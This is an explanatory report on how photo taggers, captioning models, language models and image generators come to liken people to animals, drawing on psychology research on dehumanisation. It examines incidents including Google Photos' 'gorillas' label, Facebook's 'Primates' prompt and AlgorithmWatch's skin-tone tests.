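# Dehumanising comparisons in AI outputs: people likened to animals in generated text, labels and captions

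## The systems involved and the ways an animal comparison can arise

In 2015 the Google Photos app grouped pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The app tags uploaded pictures automatically, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, so no user had typed the word.

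In this report, a dehumanising comparison is an output that labels, describes or depicts people as animals in a way that casts them as less than fully human, whether or not anyone intended it. Photo-tagging software, models that match pictures with words, captioning models, language models and image generators can all produce such outputs. These systems work differently, and animal words or features enter the output of each in a different way.

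### What each system takes in and puts out

All of these systems learn from examples, called training data, that a developer gathers, often from the web. The examples may be pictures, texts, or pictures with texts. Training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the model, which gradually bring its outputs closer to the examples. The model learns what a dog looks like from the examples, without anyone writing a rule for it. It picks up whatever regularities connect the pictures with the words, and some of those are accidental or offensive.

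An image tagger labels a picture with a few words from a fixed list, such as "beach", "dog" or "graduation". It scores each word on the list and attaches the ones that score well. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, distinguish tagging from object recognition, which a car's software uses to find obstacles. Tagging is meant to capture what is salient in a picture, and people usually read the result. Photo software uses tags for searching and grouping, and websites can use them as alt text, the written description that a screen reader speaks aloud to a blind user. A tagger can output an animal's name only if a developer put it on the list. Developers have good reason to include animals, since people photograph their pets and zoo animals.

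The other systems depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that represents a word, a text or an image. Training places the embeddings of related items close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is higher the more nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths as arrows in space. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, and the highest possible value is 1. Closeness reflects how people have used words, including their prejudices. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which names common among African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names common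 among European Americans were.

A contrastive model scores how well pictures match texts. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) after training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. During training, the model turns a batch of images and their texts into embeddings, compares every image with every text, and is adjusted to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the rest. Afterwards, anyone can use the model as a classifier by writing a list of possible labels, called a label set, and taking the label with the highest score. The method picks a label even when none on the list suits the picture. The scores also reflect patterns in the training data. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Biases in large image text AI model favor wealthier Western perspectives*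 (2023), CLIP matched the word "refrigerator" more strongly with a built-in electric appliance than with a poorer household's wooden container.

A captioning model writes a sentence about a picture. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical design in two parts. A vision part extracts visual features and labels, and a language part turns them into a sentence one word at a time, each word depending on the words before it. Unlike a tagger, the model has no fixed list of labels and can in principle write any word. It also ties adjectives and verbs to particular people in the picture, so it can describe a person as if they were an animal even when it names everything in the picture correctly. One of the two datasets that Wang and colleagues studied, Conceptual Captions, took its 3.3 million captions from alt text on the web.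 If a website publishes a tagger's mistake as alt text, a captioning model can therefore learn from it.

A language model continues the text it is given by calculating how likely each possible next word is, adding one of the likely words, and repeating. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, much of it from the web, and then give it further training, called post-training, which is meant to make it helpful and stop it producing harmful content. Many chat models now accept pictures as well. One way to build these is to connect an image encoder to an existing language model, which *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes as often cheaper than training everything from scratch. The term "vision-language model" covers these chat models as well as contrastive and captioning models.

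An image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The computer represents a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each dot (red, green and blue). *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes diffusion models as the driving force behind today's best systems. In training, software adds random noise to real pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, while the embedding of the prompt steers the process towards pictures that fit the words. The resulting picture can liken a person to an animal without using an animal word, for example by showing a human figure with a snout or a tail.

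### Representational and allocative harm

Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with systems that sort job applicants, price loans or screen tenants. These systems can cause allocative harm, which Blodgett and colleagues define as a system's unfair allocation of resources, such as credit, or of opportunities, such as jobs, to different social groups. A bad label in a photo album does not usually affect whether someone gets a job, but it can cause representational harm, which arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

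A hiring program that marks down every applicant from one district of a city causes allocative harm. If a search engine answers a query about the same district with only police photographs, the harm is representational, even if no resident loses a job. One system can cause both kinds of harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that links leadership mostly with men, which makes women leaders less visible and contributes to unfair hiring when used in recruitment. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, also lists quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some groups than for others. A photo app that misreads dark-skinned faces causes this kind of harm.

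Researchers disagree about why representational harm matters. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that some justified studying stereotypes by citing later effects, such as unfair filtering of job applications, without measuring those effects. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. They recommend treating representational harm as harmful in itself, because language helps keep some groups below others. Hardly any animal comparisons will affect somebody's income, so a researcher who counted only lost jobs and loans would miss nearly all of them.

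Katzman and colleagues hold that the harm concerns a group's standing in society and so affects every member. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) adds that people can suffer from a text about them without ever using the system that produced it. If a chat model tells a clumsy user that he is a donkey, without reference to any group he belongs to, the output is what *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) calls a harm of individual characterization, whereas a statement that his whole nation are donkeys is a representational harm.

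Corvi and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, also separate what an output does as language from its effects in the world, a distinction other writers often don't make. They class equating a group with animals as a demeaning act, along with likening the group's traits to an animal's, urging people to treat the group like animals, and threatening to do so. The harm is the effect, which they describe as further cementing a social hierarchy. They refuse to ascribe intent to a model, and define the meaning of its output by how a human reader interprets it.

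That last step seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with their view that the cementing happens at the moment of output, since a caption that nobody reads has presumably cemented nothing. This matters little for counting dehumanising comparisons, because one can count outputs without deciding when the harm begins. The refusal to ascribe intent matters more, because if the model means nothing by its words, responsibility has to lie with people: the developers, the businesses that deploy the system, the users, and sometimes a long-dead writer.

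### Four routes to an animal comparison

An image-tagging system can liken a person to an animal by mistaking what a picture shows. For example, a photo app might file a picture of a man with a full beard and a brown fleece under "bear", a tag that would be correct for another photograph. He will probably laugh, because there is no long history of demeaning men like him by comparing them to bears. Katzman and colleagues discuss the tag "gorilla" on a photograph of Black people. They point out that neither the tag nor the photograph would be a problem alone, but the pairing is demeaning because of a long history of likening Black people to gorillas.

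He also only uploaded a picture. Responsibility rests with the company that gathered the training data, chose the labels and decided how much testing was enough. With a contrastive model, more parties can share responsibility, because the person who writes the labels may work outside that company. A shop that sorts its customers' portraits using labels that include "bear" has made the error possible, whatever OpenAI or anyone else did beforehand.

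**Unprompted comparisons.** A user asks a language model for a paragraph about market day in an imaginary town, and the model writes that the traders from the next valley "swarmed over the stalls like ants". The model produced the phrase because similar phrases in its training data made it a likely continuation, not because it misread anything. The user's request was neutral, so the responsibility is again mainly the developer's, but this problem is harder than a wrong tag because writers compare all sorts of crowds to ants. Rauh and colleagues distinguish harm that a single output does by itself from harm that appears only in the aggregate, and this comparison may well belong to the second kind. One would have to generate many such paragraphs to find out whether the model compares the valley traders to insects more often than it does the townspeople.

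Captioning models can go wrong in two ways. A model may mistake a child on a climbing frame for a monkey, or it may recognise the child correctly and still write "a little monkey on a climbing frame". Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the source of the error by comparing the vision part's labels with the finished caption, and both with what human annotators wrote. If the labels are sound but the caption is not, the fault lies in the language part or in the human captions the system learned from.

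**A comparison that a user requests.** A football supporter asks an image generator to draw the rival club's fans as a flock of sheep, and it does. The supporter came up with the comparison and decides whether to publish the image, so he bears a responsibility that someone who didn't ask for such a comparison does not. The developer is also partly responsible, because post-training and filters determine which requests the system refuses.

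The size of that share depends on the target. Corvi and colleagues suggest that hierarchies among sports teams may matter less than those of race, ethnicity or religion, partly because people generally choose to join such groups and have not historically lost power or resources by belonging to them. If a nationality replaced the football club, an almost identical drawing would be a different sort of output. A developer who refused every request to draw people as animals would rule out the sheep drawing and most children's books. The rule therefore has to depend on who is in the picture, and sometimes on what the user intends to do with it, which the developer often cannot see.

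A model may repeat an animal comparison that someone else made. Suppose a student asks for a summary of an old pamphlet that calls the inhabitants of a neighbouring island "geese". The model reports the insult, attributes it to the pamphleteer and explains the quarrel over fishing rights behind it. Philosophers and linguists call this mentioning a word, as opposed to using it. Corvi and colleagues draw a similar distinction, holding that bringing a hierarchy to the reader's attention is necessary but not sufficient for cementing it. For example, a plain statement that a group faces discrimination draws attention to a hierarchy without cementing it. Rauh and colleagues note that the setting also matters, since text acceptable in the summary of a news article may be inappropriate in a customer service chat.

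When a student asks for a summary of a pamphlet that calls islanders geese, the pamphleteer is responsible for the comparison, but the developer is responsible for whether the summary attributes it to him. If the model drops the attribution and describes the islanders as geese in its own text, the student receives a comparison that nobody asked for. Translation errors can also attribute harmful language to a speaker who never used it. Software that screens for hateful content can make the opposite mistake and block people who repeat harmful words in order to refute them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) showed in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that even the recent language models of that time confused use with mention, and that this confusion led to such censorship in hate speech detection.

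## When a comparison to an animal is dehumanising

People constantly compare one another to animals, often kindly. In *Why it's so offensive when we call people animals*, the psychologist Nick Haslam (2017) mentions pet names for children and lovers, eagle-eyed observers, and football supporters who identify with their club's animal. A filter that flagged every animal word near a mention of a person would catch all of these. To identify the harmful comparisons, we need to know which qualities they deny people, and therefore which qualities people think make someone human.

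### Two ways to deny that someone is fully human

Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), complains that writers on the subject rarely explain what they mean by humanness, and he separates two meanings. Uniquely human traits are those that people think separate humans from other animals, such as reason, refinement, self-control and a moral sense. Traits of human nature, such as warmth, emotion and curiosity, are typical of people or central to them, whether or not animals share them. Haslam compares these to a bird's wings, which are central to being a bird but not unique to birds. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as a trait that is unique to humans but not part of their nature, and curiosity as the reverse.

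In three studies, Haslam and his co-workers had participants rate how uniquely human personality traits were and how much each was part of human nature. In each study, traits rated as more uniquely human tended to be rated no higher, or lower, on human nature.

If humanness has two meanings, there should be two ways of denying it. Animalistic dehumanisation denies people the uniquely human traits, so that they look coarse, childish and driven by appetite, and others regard them with disgust or contempt. A travel writer does this, without naming an animal, by reporting that the hill villagers know only hunger and lust. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies people human nature, so that they look cold, rigid and interchangeable, like machines, and others usually regard them with indifference. An example is a manager who speaks of warehouse staff as units that break down.

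Neither form of dehumanisation requires hatred. In an association test that Haslam and Loughnan ran, participants linked artists more closely with animals and businesspeople more closely with automata, though few people despise either group.

A dehumanising comparison is animalistic dehumanisation that names or depicts the animal. A model that calls a country's factory workers robots also dehumanises them, but that is mechanistic dehumanisation, which is a different subject.

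### Blatant and subtle forms

Much animalistic dehumanisation does not mention an animal. *The emotional side of prejudice* (Leyens, Paladino and colleagues, 2000) starts from the idea that people regard some emotions as typically human and so associate those emotions more with their own group. These "secondary" emotions include love, hope, contempt and resentment, and In-Mind adds nostalgia and embarrassment. People think they share "primary" emotions, such as fear, with other animals. Seeing outsiders as having the primary emotions but not the secondary ones is called infrahumanisation.

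*Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions* (2001) tested whether favouritism explains why people ascribe more secondary emotions, those considered uniquely human, to their own group than to others. Members of both high-status and low-status groups ascribed more positive secondary emotions to their own group. A second study found the same for negative secondary emotions such as resentment, which favouritism would not predict, because people who only wanted to flatter their own group would ascribe those to the other. According to *Emotional prejudice, essentialism, and nationalism* (2003), people do this without being aware of it, and they stop when the outsider is presented as an individual, for instance by full name.

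In blatant dehumanisation, people openly rate others as less human. *Intergroup metaphors* (Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer, 2016) describes a measure of this that the psychologist Kteily and three co-workers devised. Participants rate a group by moving a slider from 0 to 100 beneath five figures, from an ape on its knuckles to a modern human. American participants who rated Muslims lower were less supportive of Arab immigration and more accepting of torture in counter-terrorism. The ratings predicted such attitudes even after the researchers accounted for dislike of the group.

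Tagging a photograph of a person "gorilla" is blatant dehumanisation. A story generator that gives remorse and nostalgia to its English characters, but only fear and hunger to its foreign ones, would be infrahumanising the foreigners, though a reader could not tell from a single story. Such a story is not a dehumanising comparison as defined here, because it likens nobody to an animal. This definition leaves out such subtle cases, but it makes counting much easier, and psychologists still disagree about whether measures of subtle dehumanisation capture humanness or just liking.

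### Which animal comparisons offend

In 2011 Haslam, Loughnan and Sun published two studies of English animal metaphors, which Haslam and colleagues describe in detail. In the first, participants rated how offensive each of forty common metaphors was, what it implied about a person's character, how much they disliked the animal, and how far someone using the metaphor would see the target as less than human. The metaphors varied widely in meaning. "Puppy" suggested an agreeable person and "snake" a disagreeable one, but on average the metaphors implied that the target was depraved, disagreeable and stupid.

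The strongest predictors of offence were dislike of the animal and the suggestion that the target was less than human. These were not strongly related, so the most offensive metaphors fell into two kinds. Comparisons to rats, pigs and leeches offend because people find the animals repulsive and transfer that disgust to the person. Few people dislike apes or dogs, but comparisons to them offend because they rank the person as less than human. Haslam and colleagues call these two kinds disgust and degradation, and suggest that animalistic dehumanisation may be two phenomena instead of one.

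In the second study, participants read one of 24 versions of a scene in which one person used an animal metaphor about another. They judged the metaphor more offensive when the tone was hostile rather than joking, when the target was a woman, and when speaker and target belonged to different groups. Across all the versions, how offensive participants found the metaphor was closely related to how far they thought the speaker was denying the target human attributes. The speakers were all human, so the studies don't establish how people would judge the same words from software.

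These results create a small problem for the definition, because "less than fully human", read strictly, might cover comparisons to apes but not to rats. Haslam writes that people who call someone a rat do not imply that he is literally like one. It still seems better to count both kinds, whether the comparison ranks people below others or makes them something to get rid of. A definition that left out vermin would be useless given the history, and Haslam's 2006 account includes images of filthy vermin under animalistic dehumanisation.

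According to research that Haslam and colleagues cite, colonial "racial science" pictured Africans as ape-like and only partly evolved, and Arab militias used the same comparison for the people of Darfur. Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, note that Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats, lice and parasites, and that Hutu propaganda before and during the Rwandan genocide of 1994 called Tutsi snakes and cockroaches. The examples for pigs and dogs are much older. A medieval carving on the town church in Wittenberg shows Jews drinking from the teats of a sow, and the fourth-century preacher John Chrysostom told Christians in Antioch that the Jews had fallen to kinship with dogs.

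The same people can be the target of both kinds of comparison. Between 1938 and 1943, an Italian Fascist magazine linked Africans to apes, but linked Jews to apes, spiders, vipers, parasites and microbes. The same animal can also be linked to different groups. Loughnan, Haslam and two colleagues found that the traits people ascribe to apes overlap with stereotypes of poor whites in the United States, Britain and Australia. This makes it hard to list which pairings of group and animal to forbid. Katzman and colleagues note that any test for problematic pairings of tags and pictures needs such a list in advance, and they think a complete one is probably impossible.

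Enock and Over doubt that animal words work by making people seem less human. They had 208 people in the UK read ten short quotations about each of two invented political parties. Seven of the quotations about one party contained an animal word such as "rats" or "apes"; those about the other party were similar but had no animal words. Participants then rated the parties' members on twenty traits, chosen so that humanness and likeability varied separately. "Corrupt", for example, is uniquely human but unpleasant, and "trusting" is pleasant but shared with other animals.

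The animal words made participants more willing to endorse harm to the party. The words did not lower the party's ratings on uniquely human traits, and a further study found the same for emotions. Instead, they made its members seem more unpleasant.

If that is right, a reader who meets the sentence "they are rats" thinks worse of the party but still sees its members as people. The definition can still hold, because it concerns what an output conveys, and a reader can understand that a speaker is treating people as vermin without agreeing. The result may not apply to Black people, who, unlike the invented parties, have faced centuries of comparisons to apes. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every animal comparison makes readers see its targets as subhuman.

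### Insults, stereotypes and slurs

An insult is a dehumanising comparison only if it uses an animal to make its target seem lesser or unclean. Calling a new manager an idiot insults her, but idiots are human, and the remark is only about her. Calling someone a "chicken" uses an animal word, but it is mostly an accusation of timidity, which is also a human failing.

Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as alike and different from outsiders, with some trait serving as a mark of real membership. A stereotype can therefore be flattering, as in "Accountants are careful." A slur is a word that people use to belittle a group, and contempt is part of its meaning. Most animal names carry no such contempt, so a list of banned words can block a slur but still allow an ordinary animal name as the label for a photograph of a person. The categories can also overlap,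 since some slurs are animal names, and a sentence that calls a whole nation greedy pigs is an insult, a stereotype and a dehumanising comparison at once.

Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy treats slurs and general insults as stigmatising a group, and equating the group with an animal as dehumanising it. It classes both as demeaning. It puts animals in the same row as babies, diseases and inanimate objects. In Haslam's model, that row combines different kinds of dehumanisation, because likening a person to an object denies them warmth and will, while likening them to an animal denies them reason and restraint. Anyone using the taxonomy to count animal comparisons would have to split that row.

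"Demeaning" is also one of the four kinds of representational harm that Katzman and colleagues find in image tagging. The others are stereotyping, erasing a group, and reifying it, which means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. A tag is demeaning when it suggests that a group's members are less worthy of respect. The gorilla tag belongs here, but so does "costume" on a picture of a religious group's wedding clothes, or a tendency to apply "beautiful" less often to one group than to others. By this definition, a dehumanising comparison aimed at a social group is always demeaning, though most demeaning tags don't deny anyone's humanity. Of the demeaning cases without an animal, the closest to a dehumanising comparison is a tagger that recognises white people as "human" more accurately than it does other racial groups, which Katzman and colleagues include in the category.

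### How an output can demean without intent

Katzman and colleagues call demeaning a harm. Corvi and colleagues instead distinguish a demeaning act from its harmful effect. This distinction comes from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin argued that people do things by speaking. In the standard example, a diner asks "Can you pass the salt?" One can describe the words, the act performed in uttering them (a request), and the results, which may or may not include somebody passing the salt.

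Suppose a language model writes "the hill villagers are goats", equating a people with an animal. Corvi and colleagues describe several ways such a statement can reinforce a hierarchy: it may present the ranking as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or redraw it by denying that some group exists. The goat sentence gives a reason for ranking the villagers low, namely that they are animals.

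The theory is hard to apply to machines. Philosophers such as Paul Grice and John Searle explained what an utterance means, or what act it performs, by what the speaker intends. On those accounts, either a language model's sentences mean nothing or the model has a mind. Corvi and colleagues avoid this choice by relying on the reader's interpretation, which Austin called uptake. Readers of English recognise that calling people goats is a put-down without first having to decide what produced the sentence. The model can therefore demean the villagers even though nobody meant to.

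A follower of Grice could reply that a reader who interprets a sentence is guessing at somebody's intention, and that if there was none, the guess is wrong. Corvi and colleagues partly concede this, since they say that readers interpret a "simulated" intention, which keeps intention in the account as a kind of useful fiction. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because the villagers' complaint is the same whether the output means something or only reads as if it did.

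In a 2024 paper that Corvi and colleagues discuss, Jennifer Chien and David Danks define representational harm as effects on people's minds, such as stress or a changed understanding of their own identity. On this view, finding out whether the goat sentence had done harm would require studying the villagers and their neighbours, because reading outputs would not be enough. Corvi and colleagues treat this as a complement to their own work, which catalogues the acts. That seems fair, as long as nobody reports the number of demeaning sentences as a measure of the harm done.

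I think the hardest problem is deciding which reader's interpretation should count. Owls stand for wisdom in the West but foolishness in India, as Haslam points out. The Persian word for a shark can describe a man with little or no beard. Generated text that likened a people to owls would be flattering in one country and mocking in another. If the meaning depends on the reader, anyone labelling outputs has to say which readers they have in mind, and preferably ask some of them.

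### Hard cases

An output is a dehumanising comparison if it likens people to an animal in a way that makes them seem inferior or dirty, and if it makes the comparison itself instead of reporting someone else's. In most borderline cases, it is unclear whether the output meets one of these conditions.

"Humans are primates" fails the condition that the comparison single out some people, because it applies equally to everyone, including the speaker. The same fact becomes dehumanising if a model mentions it only when a user asks about one particular people. Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) report in *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* that narrowing the perceived gap between humans and other animals does not lead people to dehumanise others less.

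Calling soldiers "brave as lions" isn't dehumanising, because the trait it carries over is courage, which is a virtue in people. If a model says it of an entire nation, it may still be a stereotype, and Corvi and colleagues class some flattering simplifications as demeaning, but it isn't dehumanising. "Strong as oxen" needs more care. It can be a compliment to a rowing crew, but it can also be used to justify assigning a people to manual labour and denying them schooling.

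Comparing a national team's players to the animal in their nickname is usually not dehumanising, because the team chose the nickname itself. If a side calls itself the Lions, an image generator that draws the players with manes is using the team's own emblem. That choice applies only to lions, so it does not justify drawing the same players as monkeys.

A fable that gives each nation an animal treats them all alike, at least on the surface, just as "humans are primates" treats all people alike. Whether the fable is dehumanising depends on whether it ranks the animals. A story in which herons, badgers and otters quarrel over a river degrades nobody in particular, but it would degrade a nation if it cast that nation as the rats who spoil the water. Giving everyone a non-human role does not by itself stop a comparison from being dehumanising. The Nazi children's book *Der Giftpilz*, which Enock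 and Over quote, compared good people to good mushrooms and bad people to poisonous ones, and it cast Jews as the poisonous ones.

A quotation in a history lesson does not meet the last condition, because the model mentions the comparison without making it. The model has to repeat the word "cockroaches" to explain how Hutu propaganda described Tutsi. The output would become dehumanising if the model added that the propagandists had a point, or used the word for Tutsi in its own account of events.

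When a picture shows a person next to an ape, there may be no words to interpret, so the test is whether the picture invites the viewer to see a likeness. A keeper feeding a young gorilla is doing her job, and a photo album that puts a portrait beside a zoo snapshot may only be sorted by date. Two portraits with matching poses and lighting do invite the comparison, and if the person is Black, the history that Katzman and colleagues describe makes it hard to miss. Corvi and colleagues developed their framework for language, but they suggest that it could extend to images, with the viewer in the reader's place.

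Finally, the targets of an insult sometimes reclaim it and use it among themselves, as a joke or a mark of identity. Whether it is dehumanising then depends on who is speaking. Corvi and colleagues argue that this exemption can never apply to a language model, because it has no identity and so belongs to no group. That is true of what a model writes on its own account. But if a poet asks a model to correct the spelling in a poem where she uses such a word for herself, the word is still hers, and deleting it to protect her would override her choice.

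## Photo and video software that labelled people as animals

### Flickr and Google Photos in 2015

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo owned, began tagging its users' pictures automatically in early May 2015 to make them easier to search. This was several weeks before Jacky Alciné found pictures of himself under "Gorillas" in Google Photos. Some of Flickr's tags were accurate. CNNMoney (2015) gives the example of a photograph of London's Tower Bridge tagged "architecture" and "skyline". But the software also tagged a photograph of a Black man named William "ape" and "animal", and it tagged pictures of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym".

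The software also tagged a white woman wearing face paint as "ape" and "animal", and CNNMoney concluded that the software did not seem to take skin colour into account. Two photographs can't show that, because the software may have mislabelled hers for a different reason, such as the face paint. Only a count over many photographs of each group would show whether Black people received the tags more often.

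Flickr soon corrected the tags on both people, but the concentration camp tags were still there on 21 May, when a spokesman said the company was working on a fix. It had fixed those too by December, according to CNNMoney's *Flickr labeled photos with racist and offensive tags* (2015). Flickr also told users that deleting a wrong tag would help improve the software, and RTÉ's *Google "appalled" at app labelling black couple "gorillas"* describes a similar system in Google Photos. This works well enough for errors such as a beach tagged as a desert, but someone has to see an insulting tag such as "ape" before the software can learn from it, and that may well be the person in the picture.

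Alciné found the Google label on 28 June, the month after the app came out. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but had labelled a series of pictures of him and a friend at a concert "gorilla". He complained on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, replied and asked permission to examine his account data.

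The app used its labels both to group pictures and to answer searches, so Google had to fix both. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces tweets in which Zunger wrote that the app should no longer make "piles" with that label, and Alciné reported two photographs that still came up under "Gorilla" and "Gorillas". According to WNYC, Google resolved Alciné's complaint within 14 hours. Google also apologised, and Zunger promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on recognising dark-skinned faces.

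*Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (ANSA, 2015) reports that Zunger also said the app had labelled people of all races as dogs. If so, the software was generally poor at telling people from animals, but he gave no figures, and his remark doesn't show that the errors affected everyone equally. Even equal error rates would not have made the labels equally bad. Alciné told WNYC that people had used the comparison with apes to describe Black people since the days of slavery, and that "of all terms" this was the one that came up.

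Google attributed the error to having too few photographs of Black people in its training data, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). That could plausibly explain poor recognition of dark-skinned faces, but it explains less well why the software scored an ape above every other wrong label. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that correcting such a system by example would take thousands or millions of examples, not two or three. One user's complaint could therefore alert Google to the problem but could hardly correct the model.

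### Facebook's "Primates" prompt

On 27 June 2020 the Daily Mail uploaded to Facebook a video in which a white man confronts a group of Black men celebrating a birthday. The video then cuts to police officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home. More than a year later, Facebook was showing viewers the prompt "Keep seeing videos about Primates?"

Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, heard about the prompt from a friend and posted a screenshot in early September 2021. Facebook apologised the next day, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). The company called the prompt an "unacceptable error", switched off the feature that recommended topics and said it was investigating the cause. Engadget's *Facebook AI mislabels video of Black men as 'Primates' content* reports that a spokeswoman, Dani Lever, also mentioned improvements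 Facebook had made to its AI.

"Primates" is a correct biological term for everyone in the video, including the police. Like the statement "Humans are primates", it demeans people only if someone applies it selectively. Facebook presumably did not offer primate videos after every video of people, but a single screenshot can't show whether race affected the prompt. Testing that would mean running the feature on similar videos of white people and comparing the prompts, which nobody outside the company could do once Facebook had switched it off.

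The software had also attached a topic to a whole video rather than a label to a face. The prompt did not single anyone out, so viewers had to infer what in the video it referred to, though most would have done so easily.

### AlgorithmWatch's test of Apple and Google labels

A tester can get closer to the cause by altering one feature of a picture and checking whether the tags change. Katzman and colleagues call this a perturbation-based approach. Kayser-Bril altered skin colour in this way in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, which he published some time after 2020 for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on how automated systems affect society.

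The test began with a complaint from Roy A., a Berlin lawyer who campaigns against discrimination. His iPhone 8 had filed some pictures of Black people under "Tier", German for "animal". Apple had added automatic labels to its phones in 2016, and they were erratic. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's had found her own children under "Animal". But when AlgorithmWatch slightly altered the image that the lawyer had reported, Apple's software labelled both versions "People" and only the original, which had darker-skinned characters, "Animals".

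Google Vision, an online labelling service, similarly labelled only the darker version "Mammals", while labels such as "Human Body" were much the same for both. Humans are mammals, but Kayser-Bril looked through Google's image search and found that the company applied the word only to animals. He then tried other cartoon characters, and in most cases a dark overlay on the skin was enough for Google Vision to label the character an animal instead of a human.

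This is better evidence about skin colour than the screenshots from Flickr, Google Photos and Facebook, because the rest of the picture stayed nearly the same. It is still limited, because Kayser-Bril does not report how many characters he tried, and drawings may be a special case. Many cartoon characters with human bodies are animals, which might explain why the software applied an animal label to a drawing, but not why darker skin would make that label more likely.

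Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, called the result unacceptable and said several teams were investigating. She said a model can learn or even amplify biases in its data. Apple did not answer. Kayser-Bril lists other possible causes, including racist labelling by the people who tagged the training pictures and engineers who did not design for fairness. He says nobody can identify the precise cause without an independent audit. He also describes such labels as the continuation of more than two centuries of institutional racism, not a bug that anyone can "fix". That history is real, but if the cause is unknown, it is too early to rule out a technical fix.

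In 2020, AlgorithmWatch found a related error in Google's software, which labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun" and the same hand with a light-coloured overlay as "tool". Google apologised and restricted the "gun" label to results with high confidence, a less drastic measure than the one it had taken for apes.

### How Google blocked the ape labels

Google removed the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" from Google Photos. When Wired looked into the app in 2018, more than two years after the apology, the four labels were still missing, Michigan Public recounts. By then the app did not return "gorilla" even for pictures of gorillas, Kayser-Bril notes. Trusted Reviews mocked the fix in *Google's fix for its 'racist' Photos app couldn't be clunkier*, and The Markup, which investigates technology companies, described it as a patch over the problem.

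PetaPixel describes a further test that The New York Times ran in 2023. Reporters put 44 images of people, animals and objects into Google Photos and searched them. The app found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the images showed primates. This was wider than the four-word gap of 2018. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, saying the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

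Apple's photo app also found most animals but hardly any primates. A search for "gorilla" worked only when the word itself appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple probably blocked the labels on purpose, but this is not certain because the company declined to comment.

PetaPixel concludes that Google "has not fixed anything", and Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, likewise call the problem unsolved as of 2023. The test doesn't fully support these conclusions. It shows that the app would not put the word on any picture, but the block hides whether the underlying model still confuses Black people with gorillas. Google may have improved the model greatly since 2015, or hardly at all.

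The 2023 test is also too old to show how Google Photos behaves now. In June 2025, Google announced that it would open its Ask Photos search feature to more users in the United States. Ask Photos uses the classic search for simple requests such as "dogs", while Google's Gemini models work in the background on complicated ones. *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) announced a further expansion that November. People who do not opt in keep the classic search, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*.

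Two people with the same app may therefore be using different systems, and a word that Google blocked in one may not be blocked in the other. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states that the block was still in place nearly a decade after 2015, but it reports no test and doesn't mention Ask Photos. It remains unclear whether the Gemini-based search will find a gorilla or mistake a person for one.

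### What the block achieves and what it costs

If a company blocks a word, the app never displays it, however highly the model scores it for a picture. Retraining the model cannot guarantee this. Suppose an app's users store ten billion portraits and its model wrongly labels one in ten million of them "gorilla". The model would be superb by most standards, but it would still give a thousand portraits that insulting label.

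Most users lose little by comparison. Someone back from the zoo can find the gorilla pictures by date. A keeper or primatologist with thousands of such pictures loses more, but this is still an inconvenience, and other software exists. Google's judgement that the benefit did not outweigh the risk seems right as a comparison of these two outcomes, at least for an app that people use mainly for family photographs.

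Blocking the word also removes much of the outside pressure to improve the model. While an app displays its labels, users can report a bad one, as Alciné did, and journalists can run tests. Once the word is gone, the complaints stop whether or not the model has improved. The Markup saw a similar pattern in Google's web search. In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that the first result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site. Such sites soon vanished from the results for that phrase, but The Markup later found that Google had not dealt with the underlying fault.

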